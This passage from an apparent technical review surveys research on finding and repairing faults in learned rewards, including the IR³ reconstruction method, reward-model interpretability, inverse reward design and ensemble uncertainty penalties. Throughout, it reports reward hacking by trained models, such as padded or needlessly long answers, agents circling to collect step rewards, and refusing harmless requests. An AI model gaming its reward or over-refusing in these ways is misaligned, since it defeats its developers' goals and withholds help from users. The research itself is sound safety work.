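|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to laptop | 3 | −3 | 4 | 5 |
| Laptop to table | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Start to detour | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Detour to table | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

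The simplified versions make it easy to see which reward protects the laptop. (Putting the opposite number on the detour would be equally simple.) But they omit the credit for delivering the coffee, because both routes deliver it.

Jenner and Gleave added several kinds of shaping to simple rewards in a 10 by 10 grid, and the search recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from comparisons or by adversarial IRL still looked noisy afterwards. In mountain car, a standard control task, the search made rewards learned from comparisons simpler, but they also still looked noisy. The search gave clean results for shaped copies of the true mountain car reward, so the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned rewards.

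This suggests a way to look for errors without knowing the true reward, but only if there is reason to think the true reward is simple. Some of the noise may also be harmless in the environment where the agent will work. Allowing S′-redistribution as well as shaping might remove more noise, but the simplified reward could then lead to different behaviour if the dynamics changed.

### Scoring every one-word answer

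A chatbot's reward model has too many possible inputs to plot, but researchers can test every answer that is a single token (a word or part of a word). *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model had a vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

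Two models from the same developer scored words very differently. The one built on Google's language model Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mainly to slurs and words about violence, and the Llama model's went mainly to fragments of computer code. Both gave some terms for minority groups extremely low scores. The researchers suspect that these terms appear unusually often in the rejected answers in safety training data.

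They also compared the models with EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 people had chosen between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78%. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th of about 7,500 topics, but the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The website's users don't represent the public, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, but this gap is very large.

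Many of the models also gave common words higher scores, even after the researchers allowed for how positive each word was. This suggested that reward models inherit some biases from the language models they are built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested this by training reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. The Llama versions ranked words about personal achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both models still differed from a third, Qwen. Some errors in a reward model may therefore come from its base model rather than from the people who supplied the preferences.

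One-word answers are a small part of what chatbots write. A search for longer answers with very high scores found ungrammatical strings, often with emojis. A trained chatbot might never produce these strings, because developers usually penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour.

### Explaining scores in words

Other researchers look for meaningful features inside the reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally features that people can recognise. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that people can trace each score to a few features.

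*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain in words why a reward model scored one answer above another. The researchers test each explanation by adding the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Across three reward models, the explanations correctly predicted the preferred answer in 82% to 92% of cases, but only 38% to 48% passed both tests. An explanation can therefore predict a reward model's preference without naming its cause, although some explanations may have failed the tests because the edits also changed something else.

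He and colleagues used the explanations to identify six superficial behaviours that one of the models seemed to reward. One was firmer wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". Another was giving a precise range of uncertainty, although Fein and colleagues found that a plain admission of uncertainty lowers scores. Retraining the model on examples that targeted these behaviours raised its accuracy on a test of reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement may have come from more data.

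### Using a trained model as the demonstrator

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward model to train two small language models to avoid toxic text, then applied inverse reinforcement learning to their outputs. The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly, slightly more than the known reward model did. New language models trained on the recovered rewards produced about as little toxic text as the originals.

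This is weaker evidence than it seems. If a recovered reward agrees with human labels more often than the original does, it can't be an exact copy, and it may lack the mistakes an auditor wants to find. The researchers also assumed that toxicity was what mattered when they chose non-toxic outputs from the trained model as good examples and toxic outputs from the untrained one as bad examples.

Later methods try to reduce the ambiguity or make the result easier to check. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost the same. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers the reward with a Bayesian method and tests that reward by training a model on it. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), a language model proposes readable objectives based on how answers changed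 during training, and the method selects those that best explain the reward.

### How IR³ works

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, combine reconstruction, explanation and repair. Their method, IR³, starts with two versions of a language model: the baseline π₀, from before reinforcement learning, and the trained model π₁. It assumes that training maximised the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the baseline. (This β is the strength of that penalty.) For a prompt x and an answer y, the exact solution is

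π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward:

R(x, y) = β log( π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Answers that became more common must therefore have had higher rewards than answers that became less common. Suppose training raised the probability of a flattering answer from 10% to 40% and lowered the probability of a plain answer from 90% to 60%. The flattering answer's reward must then exceed the plain answer's by β × (log 4 − log ⅔), or about 1.8β.

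Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. IR³ avoids this by taking one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline for each prompt, and training a network R̂ to pick out the trained model's answer:

P(answer i is from the trained model) = exp( R̂(x, yᵢ) ) / Σ exp( R̂(x, yⱼ) ), with the sum over all five answers

Z(x) is the same for all five answers, so it cancels. With enough data, R̂ approaches R/β plus an unknown number for each prompt.

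Next, a sparse autoencoder splits the recovered reward into features. The network's last layer is a weighted sum, so the score is approximately

R̂(x, y) ≈ c + Σ ωᵢ fᵢ(x, y), with the sum over the features i

where fᵢ is how active a feature is and ωᵢ is how much it adds to the score.

To find the features responsible for reward hacking, the researchers need about 100 to 500 known examples of it. They flag a feature if its average contribution in these examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. Suppose a feature for padding usually contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.9 in the hacked answers. That is three standard deviations above normal, so they flag it. They would not flag a feature for helpfulness that rises from 1.9 to 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, even though it contributes more.

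There are four ways to repair the model. Three use further reinforcement learning, with a reward that leaves out the flagged features, subtracts them, or limits their total contribution. The fourth takes less compute. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it on the best of those that hardly use the flagged features.

### How well IR³ recovered known rewards

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on models trained with five known reward models. They also used each recovered reward to train new models from the baseline, and had GPT-4 compare the new models' answers with those of the originals. A win rate of 50% would mean GPT-4 had no overall preference.

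| Known reward model | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Pairs in the same order | Overlap in top 10% of answers | Win rate of new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

The correlation of 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the highest of the five. On average, the recovered reward reversed the order of about one pair in seven.

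The new models' KL divergence from the originals was 0.021 to 0.034, but this is weak evidence because the baseline's was only 0.046. The known reward is better evidence. In a comparison of methods, it averaged 2.15 for the baseline, 4.41 for the new model and 4.55 for the original, so the new model recovered 94% of the original's gain over the baseline. A standard method that trained directly on the same answers, without a separate reward model, did slightly better, at 4.52.

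The researchers tested detection on three kinds of reward hacking rather than on the five reward models. They measured it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer gets a higher hacking score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Kind of reward hacking | IR³ | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic task with a known true reward | 0.91 | 0.72 |
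| Needlessly long answers | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 |

In the synthetic task, subtracting the flagged features raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.38, compared with 3.95 for the best rival method. The same repair cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without making the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. But IR³ first needs examples of each kind of hacking, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated kinds.

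### What a match can establish

IR³'s formula gives a reward for any two models, even if neither was produced using a reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues used this to work out which reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model, although neither came from the other. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest. Such a reward describes how two models differ, but it doesn't show that anyone trained a model on it.

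The difference between two models can also include irrelevant changes. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a network trained to distinguish an expert's reasoning from a model's may learn to recognise style instead of quality. They therefore add the model's own reasoning to the good examples when it reaches the expert's answer, and add deliberately corrupted expert reasoning to the bad ones. IR³ has no such safeguard, so if training changed a chatbot's tone as a side effect, the recovered reward would favour the new tone even if the original reward did not.

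The formula also assumes the optimiser found the exact solution. In the earlier example of policy-gradient training, the probability of the best answer at first fell relative to that of a mediocre one. Someone who reconstructed the reward at that point would conclude that the mediocre answer had the higher reward.

A fault that the trained model never exploited may not show in its behaviour. If a robot arm never discovered the false reward for holding the cup over the sink, no reconstruction from its movements could reveal that reward. Someone with access to the original reward could still find the fault, for example by scoring every position of the cup. A reconstruction that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence that the original reward was harmless.

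Reconstructed rewards are also not unique. IR³ can't determine what number the original reward added to all answers to a given prompt, so its scores don't show whether that reward was higher for an answer to one prompt than for an answer to another. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of a reconstructed reward during one training run. Eight of them classified toxic text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers see this variety as useful because developers can choose the version that suits their task, but it is a drawback for an audit because good classification doesn't show which version is closest to the original.

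When the original reward is known, a close match between its scores and those of the reconstructed reward shows that the method works for that kind of model and training. But the reconstructed reward reverses the order of one pair in seven, and those pairs could include the errors that matter most. The overlap of about 90% among the highest-scoring answers is more reassuring, because reward hacking is most likely among those answers.

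In a real audit, the original reward is unknown, so the auditor can't compare its scores with those of the recovered reward. The auditor can instead train a new model on the recovered reward and check whether it behaves like the audited model. If it does, the recovered reward is enough to reproduce the change from this baseline with this optimiser, but a different reward might do the same. For example, if the audited model's answers are longer and more detailed, rewards for length and for detail could both pass the test. To tell them apart, the auditor would need prompts for which the best short answer is more detailed than a long one.

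## How do these findings change the way rewards are learned?

Some of the methods described earlier use signs of an error to change how they learn. Bobu and colleagues' robot learns less from pushes it can't explain, Xu and colleagues choose the horizon along with the reward, and ReQueST retrains its reward model on people's labels of imagined behaviour. Other methods target one fault from the start. Most of these require a new assumption or make the agent more cautious, and both have drawbacks.

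### Wrong dynamics: training against an opponent

A demonstrator and a learner may face different dynamics, as when a self-driving car learns from recordings of a car with different brakes. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, worked out how much this mismatch can reduce the learner's performance. Their learner is given how often the expert visits each state, but not the expert's dynamics. It uses the maximum causal entropy model to find a policy that visits each state as often as the expert does, but in the learner's own environment.

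Let d be the largest total difference between the expert's and the learner's next-state probabilities, over all states and actions, and let Rmax be the largest absolute reward. Compared with a learner whose expert faced the same dynamics, this learner's return differs by at most

γ Rmax d / (1 − γ)²

If the expert spills a cup with probability 0.1 and the learner with probability 0.2, d is 0.2, because the learner is 0.1 more likely to spill and 0.1 less likely to cross without spilling. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 18 Rmax, which is barely informative because no two policies can differ by more than 20 Rmax. At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.02.

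A simple example shows where the loss comes from. An agent chooses once between a good state, which gives 1 per step forever, and a bad state, which gives −1 per step. The expert chooses the good state but accidentally ends up in the bad one 10% of the time. The learner's choice never fails, so it should always choose the good state. But to match the expert's visits, it deliberately goes to the bad state 10% of the time. At γ = 0.9, this lowers its return from 9 to 7.2. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, and the loss in this example does grow in proportion to d, but the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8.

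The proposed solution trains the learner against an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability at each step and picks the worst action. In the example, an opponent with a 10% chance of control accounts for all the visits to the bad state. The learner can then match the expert while always choosing the good state itself, so it loses nothing once the opponent is removed after training. If the opponent has only a 5% chance of control, the learner still chooses the bad state about 5% of the time and loses about 0.95.

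Viano and colleagues tested this in five grid environments, replacing up to 20% of the expert's moves and up to 10% of the learner's with jumps to a random cell. The standard method did worse as the mismatch between the two grew, while the robust method stayed much closer to the performance of an agent that knew the true reward. When the robust method's opponent was too weak, performance fell steadily as the mismatch grew, much as it did with the standard method. An opponent that was too strong reduced performance slightly. The robust method also sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one when the expert's moves were reliable.

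The main comparison used the best-performing of four opponent strengths, a choice that requires knowing the true reward. The researchers suggest estimating d and giving the opponent control with probability d/2. They prove that the robust method has an advantage only in special cases such as the example above. In general, their bound for the robust method is looser than their bound for the standard method because it includes an extra term that grows with the opponent's strength.

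### Wrong behavioural model: learning a bias or assuming one

If people don't follow the assumed behavioural model, an algorithm could try to learn their biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They replaced the fixed behavioural model with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts what the demonstrator will do.

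As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies, demonstrations alone can't separate a person's way of planning from their reward. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two extra assumptions. The first is that the true rewards for some tasks are known. The algorithm uses these rewards to learn how the person plans, then infers the rewards for other tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal. A neural network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and then the algorithm adjusts the network and the rewards together.

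The demonstrators were simulated agents in grid worlds, with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning how the agents planned could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and relying on what is already known about them.

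In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) examined reward learning when the algorithm knows the person's bias in advance. They represented each bias as a change to the equation that defines optimal planning. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour. But with a correct model of the bias, the algorithm could learn more about the reward from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

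Suppose someone can either collect a reward of 1 immediately or walk to a goal and collect its reward ten steps later.

| Reward at the goal | Value at γ = 0.99 | Patient person's choice | Value at γ = 0.7 | Impatient person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | Goal | 0.14 | Immediate reward |
| 50 | 45 | Goal | 1.4 | Goal |

The patient person goes to the goal in both cases, so only the impatient person's choice shows which reward is there. But an algorithm has to account for the impatience to learn from that choice. If it assumes γ = 0.99 and the person takes the immediate reward, it infers that the goal is worth less than 1.1. If it models the person as impatient but wrongly assumes γ = 0.8, it infers a limit of 9.3. The correct limit is about 35. Modeling the right type of bias can therefore help even if its assumed strength is wrong, although here the algorithm would still underestimate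 a goal worth 20.

The drawback is that someone has to identify the bias first. If people have a different bias from the one in the model, the model is still misspecified.

### Incomplete reward: treating what the designer wrote as evidence

A designer may write a reward that works well in the places they had in mind but omits something that matters elsewhere. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the design environment:

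P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces there)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward.

Suppose someone designs a delivery robot for a yard where it can either cross two cells of grass or go round over four paved cells. Each paved cell costs 1. The designer considers a cost of 1 or 3 for each cell of grass and writes 3, so the robot goes round. If grass really costs 3, the true return is −4 for going round and −6 for crossing. With β = 1, the designer would then write 3 with probability

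exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 88%

If the true penalty for grass is 1, crossing has a return of −2, and the probability of writing 3 is 12%. A robot that starts with equal probability on both penalties therefore assigns 88% probability to a penalty of 3 after seeing 3 written.

There is no ice in the yard, and the written reward gives ice the same penalty as paving. Any other number would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written number provides no evidence about the true penalty for ice. If the robot initially gave a 90% probability to a penalty of 1 and 10% to a penalty of 10, those probabilities don't change.

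After deployment, the robot has to choose between a route with two paved cells and two icy ones and a route with six paved cells.

| How the robot plans | Cost of icy route | Cost of paved route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally | 4 | 6 | Ice |
| Averages over the candidate rewards | 5.8 | 6 | Ice |
| Assumes the worst candidate | 22 | 6 | Paving |

Knowing that the penalty for ice is uncertain isn't enough to keep this robot off it, because the icy route is still better under the average penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with cautious planning. In their simulations, the designer had forgotten about lava. Robots that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious ones mostly avoided it.

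This caution has drawbacks. The robot thinks the ice is 90% likely to be harmless, and if it is, going round wastes 2. If every route crossed some harmless new surface, the robot might refuse to move. It must also be able to tell ice from paving. The calculation requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward the designer might have written, so in practice researchers use a sample of those rewards.

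Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward works well in the design environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address the case where it already fails there. They keep the written reward and learn a correction g:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

The method trains an agent on the current reward and collects people's preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. It then fits g, a correction to the written reward, to those preferences and repeats the process. In the motorway task, the written reward scores stopping on the slip road above merging, so g could either raise the score for merging or lower the score for stopping. The method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour, because raising the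 other score could also reward the reference policy's mistakes. It also discourages changes where the written reward already agrees with people's preferences.

In four tasks known for reward hacking, using preferences to repair the reward matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, with the same number of preferences or fewer. It worked even when the reference policy was random. But the preferences were simulated from the true reward, and each task had three runs. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse, so the repair left some faults that a stronger optimiser could exploit.

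In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) combine a written cost function with demonstrations from an imperfect expert. They look for a cost function close to the written one, and a policy that does at least as well as the expert under that cost function. Staying close to the written function helps to choose among the many cost functions that fit the demonstrations, but the choice depends on how good the written one is.

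### Uncertain reward: penalising disagreement

A learned reward is least reliable for behaviour unlike its training data. Separately trained reward models often score such behaviour differently, so developers can train several and lower the reward where their scores differ.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large this penalty should be. They imagine an adversary that can make the lower scores more likely but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The resulting reward is

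−β log( average of exp(−r / β) )

where r is each model's score. In their version, β is also the strength of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour, although they note that the two numbers could differ. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula simplifies to

mean − variance / (2β)

Suppose eight of ten reward models score one answer at 4 and the other two score it at −4, for a mean of 2.4. All ten models score another answer at 2.

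| β | Disputed answer, full formula | Disputed answer, simplified formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| 1 | −2.39 | −3.29 |
| 0.5 | −3.20 | −8.98 |

The disputed answer still wins at β = 50 but loses at β = 10. As β grows, the full formula approaches the mean score, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest one. The simplified formula can fall below every model's score. At β = 0.5 it gives −8.98, although no model gave a score below −4. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default because small ensembles provide too little information for anything more detailed. With only five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

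The same paper shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty. A Bayesian derivation without the adversary adds variance / (2β) instead of subtracting it, so developers who want a cautious agent have to choose caution deliberately. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well the recommended penalty works in practice.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports experiments with a different formula, which divides an action's estimated value instead of subtracting from it:

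score = estimated value / (1 + λ(α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement))

Here λ, α and β are fixed weights. In a small grid with a trap that gives a misleading reward of 4, an ordinary agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode, and the new agent hardly ever did. Estimating both kinds of disagreement without discounting reduced the visits only to 13.5. Training the new agent took two to three times as much computation.

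This is weak evidence, because the simulated annotators disagreed most about the trap, which effectively marked it. One of the three gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1 there and 0.2 elsewhere. The new agent's average true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal, losing 0.1 per step. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the returns in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

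Dividing also has the wrong effect on negative values. If an action has an estimated value of −10 and disagreement makes the denominator 5, its score rises to −2. The agent would then prefer it to an action that is certain to be worth −3.

### When all the models make the same mistake

Disagreement among reward models can't reveal an error they all share. If ten models all give a reward of 10 for holding the cup over the sink, the variance is zero and so is the penalty.

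Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how often this matters for language models. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers. Reward models from the same pretrained model tended to overrate the chosen answer too, while those from other pretrained models gave it much lower scores.

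Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single model. But pretraining several models is expensive, and even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and chatbots overused formulaic answers. The models in each ensemble made similar errors about these features, so combining their scores didn't correct them.

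*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains this mathematically. If the models' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble performs as well as one trained on the true reward. If the models share an error, the loss can grow exponentially as the error grows or the KL penalty weakens. Under ideal training, overrating an answer by 1 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored answer by 2.7 when the penalty's strength is 1, and by 148 when it is 0.2.

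According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), training a reasoning model more conservatively on fixed data can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on new answers. Conservative training here means keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour, so the result isn't a direct test of penalties for disagreement.

### Feeding warnings back into the design

Developers can also use the signs of a bad reward to rewrite it, as IR³ does for a reconstructed reward.

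In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) automated the process for rewards that a language model writes as code. An agent first trains on the reward for 500 episodes. A program then checks the agent's average reward and success rate. It warns of possible reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 0.2, and it warns that the reward may be too weak if both are below 0.1. The language model revises the code up to three times, and a new agent trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

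For example, one reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It collected a lot of reward but succeeded only about 5% of the time, the pattern the first warning is meant to catch.

The main results come from tasks in which an agent has to find a key and open a door. The language model was Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out why the revisions helped:

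| How the reward was produced | Success on DoorKey | Success on KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task's own reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One attempt, with 4,500 training episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised using only the training results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using results and a general list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
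| Revised using results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from telling the language model about common faults, whether or not the program has detected one. Longer training doesn't explain the gains. Specific warnings about detected faults may add something, but their advantages over the general list and over the best of three attempts could both be due to chance.

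In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the full task description and the list of faults from the beginning, then compared each model's first attempt with its revised version on both tasks. The effect of revising ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also tried a search that kept the better of two candidates and revised it without warnings, using the same number of language model calls and training episodes. This search did slightly better than revising with warnings on DoorKey and 15 points better on KeyCorridor, but these differences could also be due to chance.

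The warnings can also hurt performance. In a small test with three runs per condition, turning off the warning about reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The researchers think false alarms had led the language model to change rewards that were working.

The clearest false alarms occurred on tasks where simulated robots run or hop. These tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the average reward could be around 2,000. The program therefore warned of reward hacking every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, the revised rewards led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained for the same number of episodes on the task's own reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with one based on whether returns were rising or falling. This stopped the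 false alarms about reward hacking but did not reliably improve performance.
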